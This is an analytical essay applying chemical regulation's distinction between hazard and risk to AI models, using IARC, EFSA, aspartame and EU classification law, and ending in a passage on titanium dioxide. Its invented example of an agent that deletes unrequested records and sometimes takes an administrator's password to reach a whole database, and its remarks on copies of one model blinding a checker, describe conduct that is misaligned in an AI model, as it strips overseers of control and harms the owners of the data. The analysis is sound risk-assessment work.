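# Hazard and risk: applying a distinction from chemical regulation to AI models

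## How chemical law separates hazard from risk

Chemical regulation distinguishes between hazard and risk. The hazard of a substance is its potential to cause a given harm, regardless of how much of it people are currently exposed to. The risk is the probability and severity of that harm, given the hazard and the amount of exposure. A litre of benzene in a sealed steel drum and a litre in an open bucket on a classroom floor have the same hazard but very different risks. A legislator who wants to control benzene has to choose whether the rule applies because benzene can cause leukaemia or because of an estimate of how much of it people breathe. Chemical law contains both kinds of rules, and a few that fall between them.

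Legislators face a similar choice over AI models, the trained networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. A law can apply to a model because of what it can do, or only after someone has assessed who uses it and with which tools and safeguards. Chemical regulation is older and better documented, so it makes sense to define the terms there first.

A hazard-based rule can cover a particular use of a substance. Whether exposure counts in deciding that a rule applies is a separate question from whether the rule covers a substance, a product, a company or a use. For example, a ban on carcinogens in face cream covers a use, but nobody has to estimate how much cream people put on before the ban applies.

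### Hazard, exposure, potency, risk

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), reviews the evidence on whether agents cause cancer. In the preamble to its monographs, IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent "capable of causing cancer", and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. *Hazard v. Risk in EU Chemicals Regulation* (2010), a law-journal article, instead uses hazard to mean the potential of something to cause harm. This usage is handier because one substance can have several such potentials. Benzene, for example, is both carcinogenic and flammable. Even specialists have mixed up the two words. The title of IARC's monograph series used the term carcinogenic *risk* from 1971 until 2019, when the agency changed it to carcinogenic *hazards* to match the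 programme's purpose.

Exposure is how much of a hazardous thing reaches someone or something it can harm, by what route and how often. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) screens the country's air for toxic pollutants, and its *AirToxScreen Glossary of Terms* divides an exposure assessment into four questions: how people come into contact with the chemical, how much of it they contact, for how long or how often, and how many people are exposed.

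Potency is how little exposure it takes to produce the harm. Two substances may both cause liver cancer, but one may do so at a thousandth of the other's dose. The idea goes back to the Renaissance physician Paracelsus. *Principles of Food Safety and Toxicological Risk Assessment* (Rivera‐González, Petrick and colleagues, 2026) quotes him in translation: "Solely the dose determines that a thing is not a poison." Rivera‐González, Petrick and colleagues are toxicologists at Abbott, Archer Daniels Midland and Cargill, food companies with an interest in how people read such findings. If Paracelsus was right, a list of everything that can cause harm at some dose would include table salt and water. A hazard-based rule therefore has to single out particular harms, usually grave ones such as cancer, and specify how strong the evidence must be.

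### The Red Book's four steps

The usual order of work comes from an American committee that sat from October 1981 to January 1983. Critics had attacked federal decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos, and Congress wanted to know whether organising the science differently would help. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), soon became known as "the Red Book". The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still treated its scheme as the paradigm. The details are in the Red Book's chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, published by the National Academies.

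*Hazard identification* means determining whether a chemical has a causal link to a particular health effect. The answer is in theory yes or no, but few chemicals come with definitive human data, so assessors weigh four kinds of evidence: studies of people, long-term animal tests, quick laboratory tests of whether the substance causes mutations, and comparisons of its molecular structure with those of known carcinogens. The committee considered human studies the most convincing and animal tests the most commonly available. It also argued against waiting for human data, because nobody wants to release a new substance and discover years later that it is a powerful carcinogen.

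*Dose-response assessment* establishes how the probability of the effect changes with the size of the exposure, which is how potency enters the assessment. In the standard rodent test of the time, one group of animals received the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group received half of that, and a third received none. People usually meet far lower doses, so the assessor has to extrapolate to lower doses as well as from rodents to humans. The largest experiment then on record used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1 per cent, whereas regulators often cared about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The committee drew several mathematical curves through the same mouse data on benzopyrene. All of them fitted about equally well at the doses in the experiment, but they gave different estimates of risk at lower doses. The committee thought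 no practicable experiment could show which curve was right, so assessors also had to consider biological plausibility.

*Exposure assessment* measures or estimates the intensity, frequency and duration of human contact with the chemical, and identifies the route and the groups of people exposed. A solvent with a toxic vapour gives a much higher exposure in a small, badly ventilated room than outdoors. Some of those exposed, such as pregnant women and young children, may be unusually susceptible. For a chemical not yet on the market, the assessor has to estimate future exposures.

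*Risk characterisation* combines the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of how much harm will occur, with its uncertainties. The committee said this last step needs no new science, though how the assessor chooses to group people of different sensitivity can still change the estimate.

The committee called all of this risk assessment. It used *risk management* for deciding what to do, which can also take account of costs, engineering and politics. It urged agencies to keep the two distinct in their reasoning but advised against housing them in separate organisations.

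According to the National Academies committee, an assessment may stop after hazard identification if the assessors find no adverse effect, or if an agency chooses to act without further analysis "for reasons of policy or statutory mandate". Lawmakers who adopt a hazard-based rule decide in advance to stop after hazard identification.

### Putting numbers on exposure

For some carcinogens, EPA calculates risk by multiplying potency by exposure. Potency is expressed as a *unit risk estimate*, an upper bound on the extra lifetime risk of cancer from breathing air with one microgram of a pollutant per cubic metre. Exposure is the pollutant's concentration in the air. If the unit risk estimate is 3 in a million, up to three extra people per million might develop cancer after a lifetime of breathing air at one microgram per cubic metre, and up to six at two micrograms. At a concentration of zero,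 the pollutant poses no risk but is still a hazard.

For harms other than cancer, EPA compares the exposure with a reference level at which it expects no adverse effects. The ratio is the *hazard quotient*:

$$\text{hazard quotient} = \frac{\text{exposure}}{\text{reference level}}$$

Lasting harm is unlikely when the hazard quotient is 1 or below. The potential for harm grows as the quotient rises above 1, but the quotient doesn't show how fast, and EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* warns against reading it as a probability. When several pollutants affect the same organ, assessors add their quotients, so two pollutants at 0.6 each come to 1.2 although neither exceeds 1 alone. Despite its name, a hazard quotient belongs on the risk side of the distinction because its numerator is exposure.

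The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) turns the fraction over. As Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*, define it,

$$\text{margin of exposure} = \frac{\text{reference point}}{\text{estimated exposure}}$$

so here a large number is the reassuring one. The reference point is a dose read off the dose-response curve. For substances that damage DNA and cause cancer, EFSA prefers a cautious (lower-confidence-limit) estimate of the dose at which 10 per cent of test animals develop tumours. With that reference point, a margin of 10,000 or more counts as "low concern". The 10,000 is 100 × 100: a factor of 100 for the differences between animals and people and among people, and another 100 for uncertainty about how the cancer develops and about the reference point itself. Before 2005 the advice for such substances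 had simply been to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which gave officials no way of telling which one to deal with first.

One example is ethyl carbamate, a contaminant of some foods and alcoholic drinks. *Ethyl carbamate in Swedish and American smokeless tobacco products* gives a reference point of 0.3 mg per kilogram of body weight a day and a highest estimated intake from food, excluding alcohol, of 1 microgram a day. For a 60 kg adult (the weight the published figures imply), the reference point is 18 mg, or 18,000 micrograms, a day, so the margin is 18,000. At an intake of 1.8 micrograms a day, the margin would fall to 10,000.

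The two ratios are closely related. If a regulator gets the reference level by dividing the reference point by a safety factor *U*, the hazard quotient equals *U* divided by the margin of exposure. With the customary *U* of 100 for substances that do not damage DNA, a quotient of 1 is equivalent to a margin of 100. Neither ratio is a probability. Bennekou and colleagues recommend the margin for setting priorities and say that it does not directly equate to risk.

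### Aspartame, 2023

In July 2023 two expert bodies, IARC and JECFA, announced their findings on the sweetener aspartame in a single press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). IARC classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B). JECFA, the food-additives committee that WHO runs jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, kept its acceptable daily intake at up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two findings appeared to conflict.

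IARC sorts agents into four groups: carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) and not classifiable (3). An agent's group depends on the strength of the evidence that it can cause cancer at all. *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs*, a poster by Schubauer-Berigan (2019), lays out the combinations of evidence. Any one of three kinds is enough for 2B: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, or strong evidence about a mechanism from experimental systems. IARC placed aspartame in 2B because of limited evidence from human studies of a type of liver cancer. The animal and mechanistic evidence was also limited.

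IARC's *Questions and Answers* (2018) describes the classification criteria as focusing on the strength of the available evidence, so an agent's group does not indicate its potency. Group 1 contains both tobacco smoking and processed meat because the evidence that each can cause cancer is strong, though smoking kills far more people. An agent in Group 2B could prove more potent than one in Group 1.

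JECFA asked what happens at the amounts people consume. Its daily limit of 40 mg per kg of body weight is 2,800 mg for a 70 kg adult. A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg of aspartame, so an adult of that weight would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other sources. The quotient of intake to limit for one 300 mg can is about 0.11.

So the findings do not conflict, because IARC graded the evidence for a hazard, while JECFA judged the risk at given intakes. They would have conflicted only if one body had held that aspartame causes cancer in people and the other that it cannot do so at any dose. JECFA also reviewed the cancer evidence and thought the association in humans "not convincing". That fits Group 2B, which IARC and JECFA describe as the category for evidence that is limited and falls short of convincing. The two bodies therefore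 more or less agreed on hazard identification, the first of the Red Book's steps, and JECFA went on to assess risk. In Nutrition Insight's *Sweet relief?*, WHO's nutrition director, Francesco Branca, described JECFA's procedure as moving from hazard identification, through real-life exposure, to a conclusion about risk.

### Rules that stop at the hazard, and rules that go on

IARC says in its preamble that identifying a cancer hazard should lead to some protective action, either directly or through a risk assessment. It recommends no laws, but legislators have taken both routes.

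The best-known American case of the direct route is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to federal food law in 1958. Under the clause, the Food and Drug Administration may not find a food additive safe if it induces cancer in people or animals that eat it, or in other appropriate tests, regardless of how much of it people would eat. Congress added a matching clause for colour additives in 1960, and in January 2025 the agency used that clause to revoke permission for the dye Red No. 3 in food. High doses had caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans. The Delaney Clause covers only food additives, so it does not apply to the same compound in house paint.

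The EU's 2009 pesticide law contains similar provisions, called *cut-off criteria*. Regulators cannot approve a pesticide's active ingredient if it falls into the top two categories for causing mutations. They also cannot approve one that falls into the top two categories for cancer or harm to reproduction, or one that disrupts hormones, unless human exposure is negligible under realistic conditions of use, for instance in a closed system. This exception brings exposure back into the hazard test, but the applicant must show that exposure is negligible, not merely tolerable. Substances that pass the cut-off criteria still go through an ordinary risk assessment.

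An assessment may stop at hazard identification, the first of the four steps, for several reasons. IARC identifies hazards even where the risk looks low, because low exposures may be widespread and in many populations nobody knows the levels. Rivera‐González and colleagues give another reason from microbiology. Bacteria multiply, so a small contamination may grow, and the mere presence of a pathogen in food pushes officials towards a hazard-based decision, whereas they usually manage chemicals by dose. For carcinogens, *Hazard v. Risk in EU Chemicals Regulation* raises in a note the possibility that lawmakers assumed no dose is free of risk, which many scientists dispute for at least some substances.

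EFSA's scientific committee used both approaches in a 2005 opinion that Bennekou and colleagues summarise. It recommended the margin of exposure for DNA-damaging carcinogens found in food, whatever their origin, but held that, in principle, nobody should deliberately add such substances to food.

An exposure limit is the simplest risk-based rule. It keeps a substance legal but restricts the amount, and regulators can base it on figures such as JECFA's 40 mg. The limit depends heavily on the dose-response research behind it. Bisphenol A, an ingredient of many plastics, is an example. *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation*, a June 2026 paper from the campaign group ChemSec, describes how EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram in 2006, cut it tenfold in 2015 and cut it by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023. The tolerable amount fell about 200,000-fold in seventeen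 years under the same type of rule.

### What a classification sets off in the EU

Much EU chemical law depends on how substances are classified. Under Article 3 of the 2008 regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), a substance that meets the criteria for physical, health or environmental hazards "is hazardous and shall be classified". Suppliers classify most substances themselves, but the European Commission normally sets a single EU-wide classification for carcinogens and a few other severe hazard classes. For cancer, mutations and reproductive harm, the categories are 1A (known, mainly from human evidence), 1B (presumed, mainly from animal evidence) and 2 (suspected). Like IARC's groups, these categories mainly reflect the strength of the evidence.

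Classification on its own mostly creates a duty to label, with a pictogram and standard phrases about the danger and precautions. The heavier consequences come from other laws that the CLP category triggers.

- REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, bars the sale to the general public of substances in categories 1A and 1B, and of mixtures that contain them above set concentrations (entries 28 to 30 of its Annex XVII). The same categories also qualify a substance for the list of "substances of very high concern", from which the EU selects those that companies may use only with authorisation.
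- The 2009 Cosmetics Regulation, in Article 15, prohibits category 2 substances in cosmetics unless the EU's scientific committee has found them safe there. For 1A and 1B the exception is much narrower, and requires among other things that no suitable alternative exists.
- The pesticide cut-offs for cancer, mutations and reproductive harm refer to the same categories.

A change of category can therefore remove a substance from several markets at once, even if no one has assessed exposure there. *Hazard v. Risk in EU Chemicals Regulation* objects that this happens "regardless of the actual risks" of the products concerned.

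The EU's *generic risk approach* falls between these automatic consequences and a full risk assessment. Regulators consider exposure only once and in general terms. If a substance is a carcinogen, for example, and consumers widely use the type of product that contains it, regulators consider harmful exposure likely enough to assume. They then restrict the substance without calculating exposure for each product. Article 68(2) of REACH already allows a version of this, letting the Commission restrict 1A and 1B substances in consumer uses by a shortened procedure. ChemSec contrasts the generic approach with *specific risk assessment*, in which authorities estimate the exposure for a particular use and act only if it exceeds a safe level. The group wants the generic approach for all the most harmful substances, while much of industry wants the opposite.

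Whether to call the generic approach hazard-based is a matter of preference. Applying such a rule to a product involves checking only the hazard class and the type of use, so at that stage the rule works like the Delaney Clause, although the people who wrote it considered exposure.

### Five terms for AI

People rarely use an AI model by itself, so a few more terms are useful. A *model* is the trained network. A *system* is the model together with the software, tools, permissions and interface around it. A *capability* is something a model can do, either spontaneously or when someone elicits it. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do in given conditions. An *affordance* is something the setting lets a model do, such as run code, send email or reach the internet.

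## What hazard, dose and exposure mean for an AI model

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that people who write about AI often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from. To use "hazard", "dose" and "exposure" as a toxicologist would, we have to find an AI counterpart for each term. In the pairings below, a *run* is one task that a model carries out from start to finish, such as answering a question or tidying a database.

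| Chemical term | Counterpart in AI | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | The model, in one particular version | The same model can sit inside many systems, as the same solvent can sit inside many products. |
| Harmful effect | One named kind of harm, such as deleted records or working malware | A model, like benzene, can have several hazards, and each needs its own assessment. |
| Potency | The probability of the harm per run, under stated conditions | A model that fails in 1 run of 100 needs far fewer runs to do harm than one that fails in 1 of 10,000. |
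| Dose | The number of runs | Each run is another occasion for the harm, and runs are countable. |
| Route of exposure | The affordances through which outputs take effect, such as advice on a screen, executed code or sent email | A vapour may be deadly to breathe and harmless behind glass, and a wrong command may be harmless as text and costly once a computer executes it. |
| Exposed population | Everyone and everything the outputs can reach | People breathe a factory's fumes without buying its products, and a ranking tool that only the employer uses can cost an applicant the job. |
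| Vulnerability | How badly a given output harms those it reaches | A deletion is a nuisance to a firm with backups and a disaster to one without, much as the same dose may harm a child more than an adult. |

If we treat the model, rather than the whole system, as the substance, tools and permissions count as exposure. A company that withdraws a tool then lowers the risk but not the model's hazard. Someone who treats the whole system as the substance would say the same change reduces the hazard. Either choice works, as long as it stays the same throughout an argument.

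Of the terms borrowed from chemical regulation, potency and dose fit AI models least well. A chemical's potency figure holds only for a given species and route of exposure, but a model's failure rate can change with much smaller differences. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a query, with no intent to trick the model, can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For misuse, potency should also cover how little skill the user needs, which the probability per run doesn't measure.

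### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The Red Book has no separate step for vulnerability and deals with susceptible groups under exposure. Researchers who study natural disasters treat vulnerability as a separate component of risk, and *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024, *Philosophy & Technology*) applies the same scheme to AI.

The main illustration is a volcano. The hazard is the eruption, with its frequency, intensity and duration. The exposure is the people, buildings and other assets in its way. Vulnerability is how easily the eruption harms them, which depends on factors like shelters and evacuation plans. If any of the three is missing, there is no risk. Each component also suggests its own remedy. Nobody can prevent an eruption, but a government can reduce exposure by refusing building permits near the crater and reduce vulnerability by building shelters.

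Zanotti and colleagues then describe three kinds of AI system, and a different component matters most in each. The main concern with software that detects skin cancer is the hazard, because even an accurate system can miss a tumour and the patient may die. With a recommender system, which picks the videos or products that a website shows, the main concern is exposure. Any one suggestion does little harm, but the system reaches practically everyone who goes online. The main concern with social robots for older people or autistic children is the users' vulnerability, since the robots reach few people and most of their errors are breaches of manners.

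Large language models don't fit neatly into any one of these cases. The paper calls them "multi-hazard systems" because the same model can misdiagnose a patient, misjudge the stock market or help someone write malware. Customers can also *fine-tune* a model (train it further) for purposes its developer never anticipated, so nobody can list all the hazards in advance. The paper recommends keeping language models out of some critical uses, releasing new systems to a limited number of users first, giving priority to vulnerable groups and monitoring throughout. It acknowledges that some risks may appear only at the scale of a whole society, and that a trial big enough to reveal them could do damage itself.

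Their use of "hazard" differs from the chemical one. They count banning asbestos and keeping language models out of medical diagnosis as hazard reduction, whereas a toxicologist would say that both measures reduce exposure. Asbestos fibres can still cause cancer after a ban, and a model that no hospital uses can still misdiagnose. They also often include the probability of the harmful event in the hazard, which makes sense for an eruption but not for benzene in a drum. The chemical usage seems safer for rules about models. Otherwise a developer could claim to have removed a hazard by forbidding a use, even though the model could still cause the same harm if someone ignored the prohibition.

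Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had already put the three components into an equation:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability}$$

The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the equation is not meant for calculation. The paper gives the example of a chemical plant, whose owner can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals, building far from homes or giving workers protective clothing. It sorts AI safety research the same way. Alignment research, which tries to make models less inclined to deceive or seek power, reduces the model's hazards, while monitoring reduces exposure and robustness research reduces vulnerability.

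Some authors add a fourth component. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest dividing by the ability to cope, which they point out may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds "response", meaning the measures already in place against the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, instead defines an actor's vulnerability as its exposure and sensitivity taken together. The experts rated AI users as extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power, and the companies that supply computing and data as minimally vulnerable to most of the 24 risks. These ratings already include exposure, so using them in the equation above would count exposure twice.

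### Bogen's comparison with environmental health

Miranda Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, starts with PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals found in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and by the time public research caught up, decades later, the chemicals were in water supplies and people's blood. Bogen thinks something similar is happening with AI. She is more interested in how American regulators learned to deal with slow, cumulative harm than in whether models might help someone build a weapon, which is mostly why chemicals come up in AI policy debates.

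One of her examples is hiring software. If a tool rejects a candidate outright, people can see and contest the decision. A tool that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower may do as much damage over many applications, but the damage is much harder to see. As with a carcinogen, a statistician might show that the group was harmed without being able to identify which members would otherwise have been hired.

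Her history of regulation is largely about assumptions. In the 1970s American agencies derived very different risk estimates from the same studies because they extrapolated to low doses in different ways. The Red Book made those disagreements easier to locate but didn't end them. Regulators have also long assumed that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption, and according to Bogen no new epidemiological data prompted the order. She argues that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions. She sees the same danger when a developer declares a model fit for release and outsiders can't tell how much the choice of test determined that conclusion.

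Bogen also quotes the risk-communication expert Peter Sandman, who proposed that risk equals hazard plus outrage. By "hazard" Sandman meant magnitude times probability, which is what toxicologists call risk, so his formula can't be combined with the equation above. He argued that experts who dismiss public anger lose the public's trust, even when their data are good.

Bogen admits that the comparison has limits. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, whereas new AI models keep appearing and minor tweaks can change how safe they are. Restricting systems that produce information also raises questions of free expression that industrial chemicals don't, but those questions belong to risk management and don't affect what counts as hazard or exposure. Tweaks are a more serious problem here, because they raise the question of whether a modified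 model is still the same substance. Bogen also writes of AI harms that accumulate "at a low dose" without saying what a dose of AI is, a gap she doesn't list among the limits. Her comparison is therefore more useful as advice about institutions and evidence than as a method of measurement.

### One failure in 10,000 runs

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company uses an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, to maintain its customer records. In 1 run out of 10,000 the agent deletes records that nobody asked it to delete, so the probability per run is *p* = 0.0001. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs pass without a deletion is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Therefore

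$$\text{chance of at least one deletion} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Runs | Chance of at least one deletion | Expected number of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 100 |

The model is the same in every row, so its hazard and potency are the same. Only the dose has changed.

The chance of at least one deletion and the expected number of deletions are almost equal when both are small, but the gap widens as the number of runs grows. At 10,000 runs the expected number is 1 but the chance is only 63 per cent, because some batches of 10,000 runs contain two or three deletions and others contain none. The two are easy to confuse. In a footnote about a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million failure rate, Angell and colleagues give the formula for the chance but put its value at about 1, which is the expected number.

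A developer who tests this agent 100 times before release has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no deletions. The developer would need about 30,000 test runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Toxicologists have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, whereas developers have to extrapolate from hundreds or thousands of test queries to the billions that the public sends.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of test queries to a much larger number. They estimate the probability that each test query elicits the bad behaviour, fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. However,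 their test queries came from the same source as the queries they were forecasting, and real users' queries won't.

Jones and colleagues also let *p* vary from query to query. If query *i* has probability $p_i$, the formula becomes

$$\text{chance of at least one failure} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

For a fixed set of independent runs with a given average probability of a deletion, uneven probabilities can only raise the chance of at least one deletion. If 9,999 queries are perfectly safe and one always causes a deletion, the average is still 1 in 10,000, but a deletion is certain. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so an average failure rate can leave out a lot about the risk.

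Restricting an agent's permissions can reduce the harm from each failure. Suppose the agent can write to the whole customer database, and a deletion costs the company €1 million on average. The company then restricts each run to a single customer's folder, and the average cost falls to €1,000. The model is unchanged and attempts deletions as often as before. A million runs still bring 100 deletions, but the expected loss falls from €100 million to €100,000. The general rule that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires is called the *principle of least privilege*, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list it among the standard principles of safe design. The company should measure *p* again after the change, since an agent whose commands fail may try others.

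### Copies that fail together

The formula assumes that runs fail independently, which is doubtful when they use copies of a single model. Suppose the company starts identical copies in batches of 100, all on the same instruction, and either every copy in a batch deletes records or none does. The 10,000 runs then amount to only 100 independent trials. The chance of any deletion falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, but if one copy deletes records, so do the other 99 in its batch. The expected number of deletions is still 1. A company that can restore only one folder a day would much prefer independent failures.

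Real copies fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, because they usually work on different tasks and a language model's output is partly random. Even partial dependence weakens any safeguard that relies on a second opinion. If one copy of the agent checks another and each misses a dangerous deletion in 1 case out of 10,000, both would miss it in 1 case out of 100 million if their errors were independent, but in 1 out of 10,000 if they had the same blind spot. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of shared failure "monoculture collapse" and describes the danger as highest when all the agents use the same base model.

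Buying the checker from another company may help less than hoped. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors.

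For small *p* the run formula is nearly the same as microbiologists' standard dose-response curve, which assumes that each bacterium has an equal and independent chance of causing an infection. Cornforth, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment*, tested this assumption on *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which infects insects. Each bacterium makes a toxin that helps all of them by perforating the insect's gut. The researchers varied the doses of spores and toxin separately in moth larvae and found that the effect of each depended on the amount of the other. Deaths also rose more sharply with the toxin dose than independence allows. When they fitted the usual curves to high doses and extrapolated down, they overestimated deaths at one low dose by about 87 per cent in one experiment and 160 per cent in another. Chandrasekaran and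 Jiang (2021), in *A dose response model for Staphylococcus aureus*, likewise had to include cooperation between bacteria to fit data on a species that infects people.

If agents that exchange messages or share tools can help one another in a similar way, the error for AI would be in the opposite direction, because developers extrapolate from few agents to many. A rate measured on single agents would underestimate the harm from a large group. Assessors would then need to calculate risk differently, but hazard and exposure would still be distinct.

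### Where the comparison needs adjusting

**Copying.** A factory has to make every litre of benzene, which limits exposure. Copying a model costs almost nothing, though running it costs money, and demand can grow very quickly. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, as Zanotti and colleagues mention. The distinction between hazard and exposure fits this case well, since the hazard of each copy stays constant while exposure grows. But an exposure estimate soon goes out of date. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can count the runs and cap them. If it publishes the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall them all. Assessors then need a forecast or an upper bound for exposure, as they do for a chemical that isn't yet on the market.

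Toxicologists can express a dose of aspartame in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For an AI model, one could count queries, runs, actions, hours or users, and the choice affects how alarming a figure looks. Suppose each run of the company's agent consists of 50 actions, and an employee starts 20 runs a day. The same failure rate is then 1 in 500,000 per action, or a 52 per cent chance of at least one failure per employee per year.

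Food-safety assessors face the same problem, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) advises them to state the denominator of a probability clearly. Its guidance on microbiological risk assessment gives the example of a supplier whose tins each have a 0.0001 probability of containing botulinum toxin. Ten million of these tins would include about 1,000 toxic ones. A 0.01 probability that a single tin anywhere in the world is toxic in a given year is a hundred times larger but far less worrying.

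Without an agreed unit, the idea of exposure still makes sense, but nobody can calculate a hazard quotient or a margin of exposure for a model, because each divides one dose by another. There may never be a single unit. Just as biologists count bacteria and toxicologists weigh chemicals, AI assessors might measure exposure to harmful advice in queries and exposure to agents in hours of operation.

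**Fine-tuning.** The buyer of a model can make it more hazardous by training it on a few hundred examples, and some changes need no training at all. Angell and colleagues deliberately make unsafe versions of models by adding a fixed set of numbers to their internal activations, the intermediate results that a network computes as it runs. This is similar to reacting one chemical into another, which produces a new substance with its own hazards. Assessors can likewise treat a fine-tuned model as a new version that needs a new assessment. They can also include in the original's hazard whatever it could become with modest effort, much as drug laws control precursor chemicals. So the distinction between hazard and risk only needs adjusting, though Bogen's worry about proliferation still applies, because there may be far more versions than anyone can assess.

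**Built-in safeguards.** Gloves and fume hoods are separate from the chemical, but a model can be trained to refuse dangerous requests, which makes the safeguard part of the model. Denatured alcohol is similar, because it contains an additive to stop people drinking it. Built-in refusal usually makes a harmful answer less likely but not impossible. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them on a single try, and to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries. A hazard assessment should therefore report one result for the model as supplied and another with its safeguards removed or defeated. Which result a rule should use depends on how easily a user could remove the safeguards.

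### When a model enlarges its own exposure

An AI agent with the right tools might find a password, give itself wider permissions or start more copies of itself. How far people and property are exposed to the model would then depend partly on what the model does, whereas benzene can't act to increase exposure to itself.

The company has restricted each run to one folder, so it expects a deletion to cost €1,000. Suppose that in one of every ten deletions the agent first finds an administrator's password and uses it to reach the whole database, at a cost of €1 million. The average cost per deletion is then 0.9 × €1,000 + 0.1 × €1,000,000, or €100,900. A million runs cost the company about €10 million instead of the €100,000 it expected, although *p* is still 1 in 10,000.

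Chemistry and biology offer partial parallels. An acid can eat through its container, and EU law classifies corrosion of metals as a separate hazard. Bacteria multiply in food. But a chemist can measure how fast the acid corrodes steel, and a microbiologist can estimate bacterial growth from time and temperature. An agent's reach is harder to predict because it depends on what the agent happens to have access to, such as a carelessly stored password, and on how well the model can use it.

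Access still counts as exposure, and the ability to gain access still counts as a capability. But the usual process, in which one group of assessors studies the hazard, another estimates the exposure, and a third combines the results, works only where a barrier holds whatever the model does. For example, the model might run on a computer that has no network connection and whose output nobody carries elsewhere. Without such a barrier, assessors have to estimate exposure from everything the model could reach, and they have to test its capabilities to find that out.

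## Deciding whether a property is intrinsic: the titanium dioxide case

A hazard is supposed to belong to the thing itself, not to its surroundings. CLP, the EU regulation on classification and labelling, accordingly reserves the carcinogen category for substances with an intrinsic property to cause cancer. But it never defines "intrinsic property", as the Dutch public-health institute RIVM (2025) points out. The missing definition hardly matters for benzene, but it mattered a great deal for titanium dioxide, a white powder that causes tumours in rats by overfilling their lungs. EU agencies and courts argued about the powder from 2016 to 2025, and the EU's highest court ended the case without ruling on what "intrinsic" means.

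### How the powder became a suspected carcinogen

Manufacturers use titanium dioxide as a white pigment in paints, plastics, paper, cosmetics, medicines and toys. IARC put it in Group 2B in 2006 because animals had developed lung cancer after inhaling high doses of fine particles, according to *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR).

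In May 2016 the French agency ANSES proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a category 1B ("presumed") carcinogen by inhalation. The proposal went to the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC), which, despite its name, looks only at hazard when it advises on classification. On 14 September 2017 the committee adopted, by consensus, an opinion that supported the weaker category 2 ("suspected"). The European Commission followed that advice in a regulation dated 4 October 2019 and published on 18 February 2020.

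The entry covered titanium dioxide only as a powder in which at least 1 per cent of the particles have an aerodynamic diameter of 10 micrometres or less. Larger particles mostly stay in the upper airways, and people cough them up. A labelling guide from the Italian toy-makers' association Assogiocattoli (2021) explains that classification depended only on the fraction of particles responsible for the health effect. Solid mixtures containing 1 per cent or more of titanium dioxide also had to carry a warning that hazardous dust may form during use.

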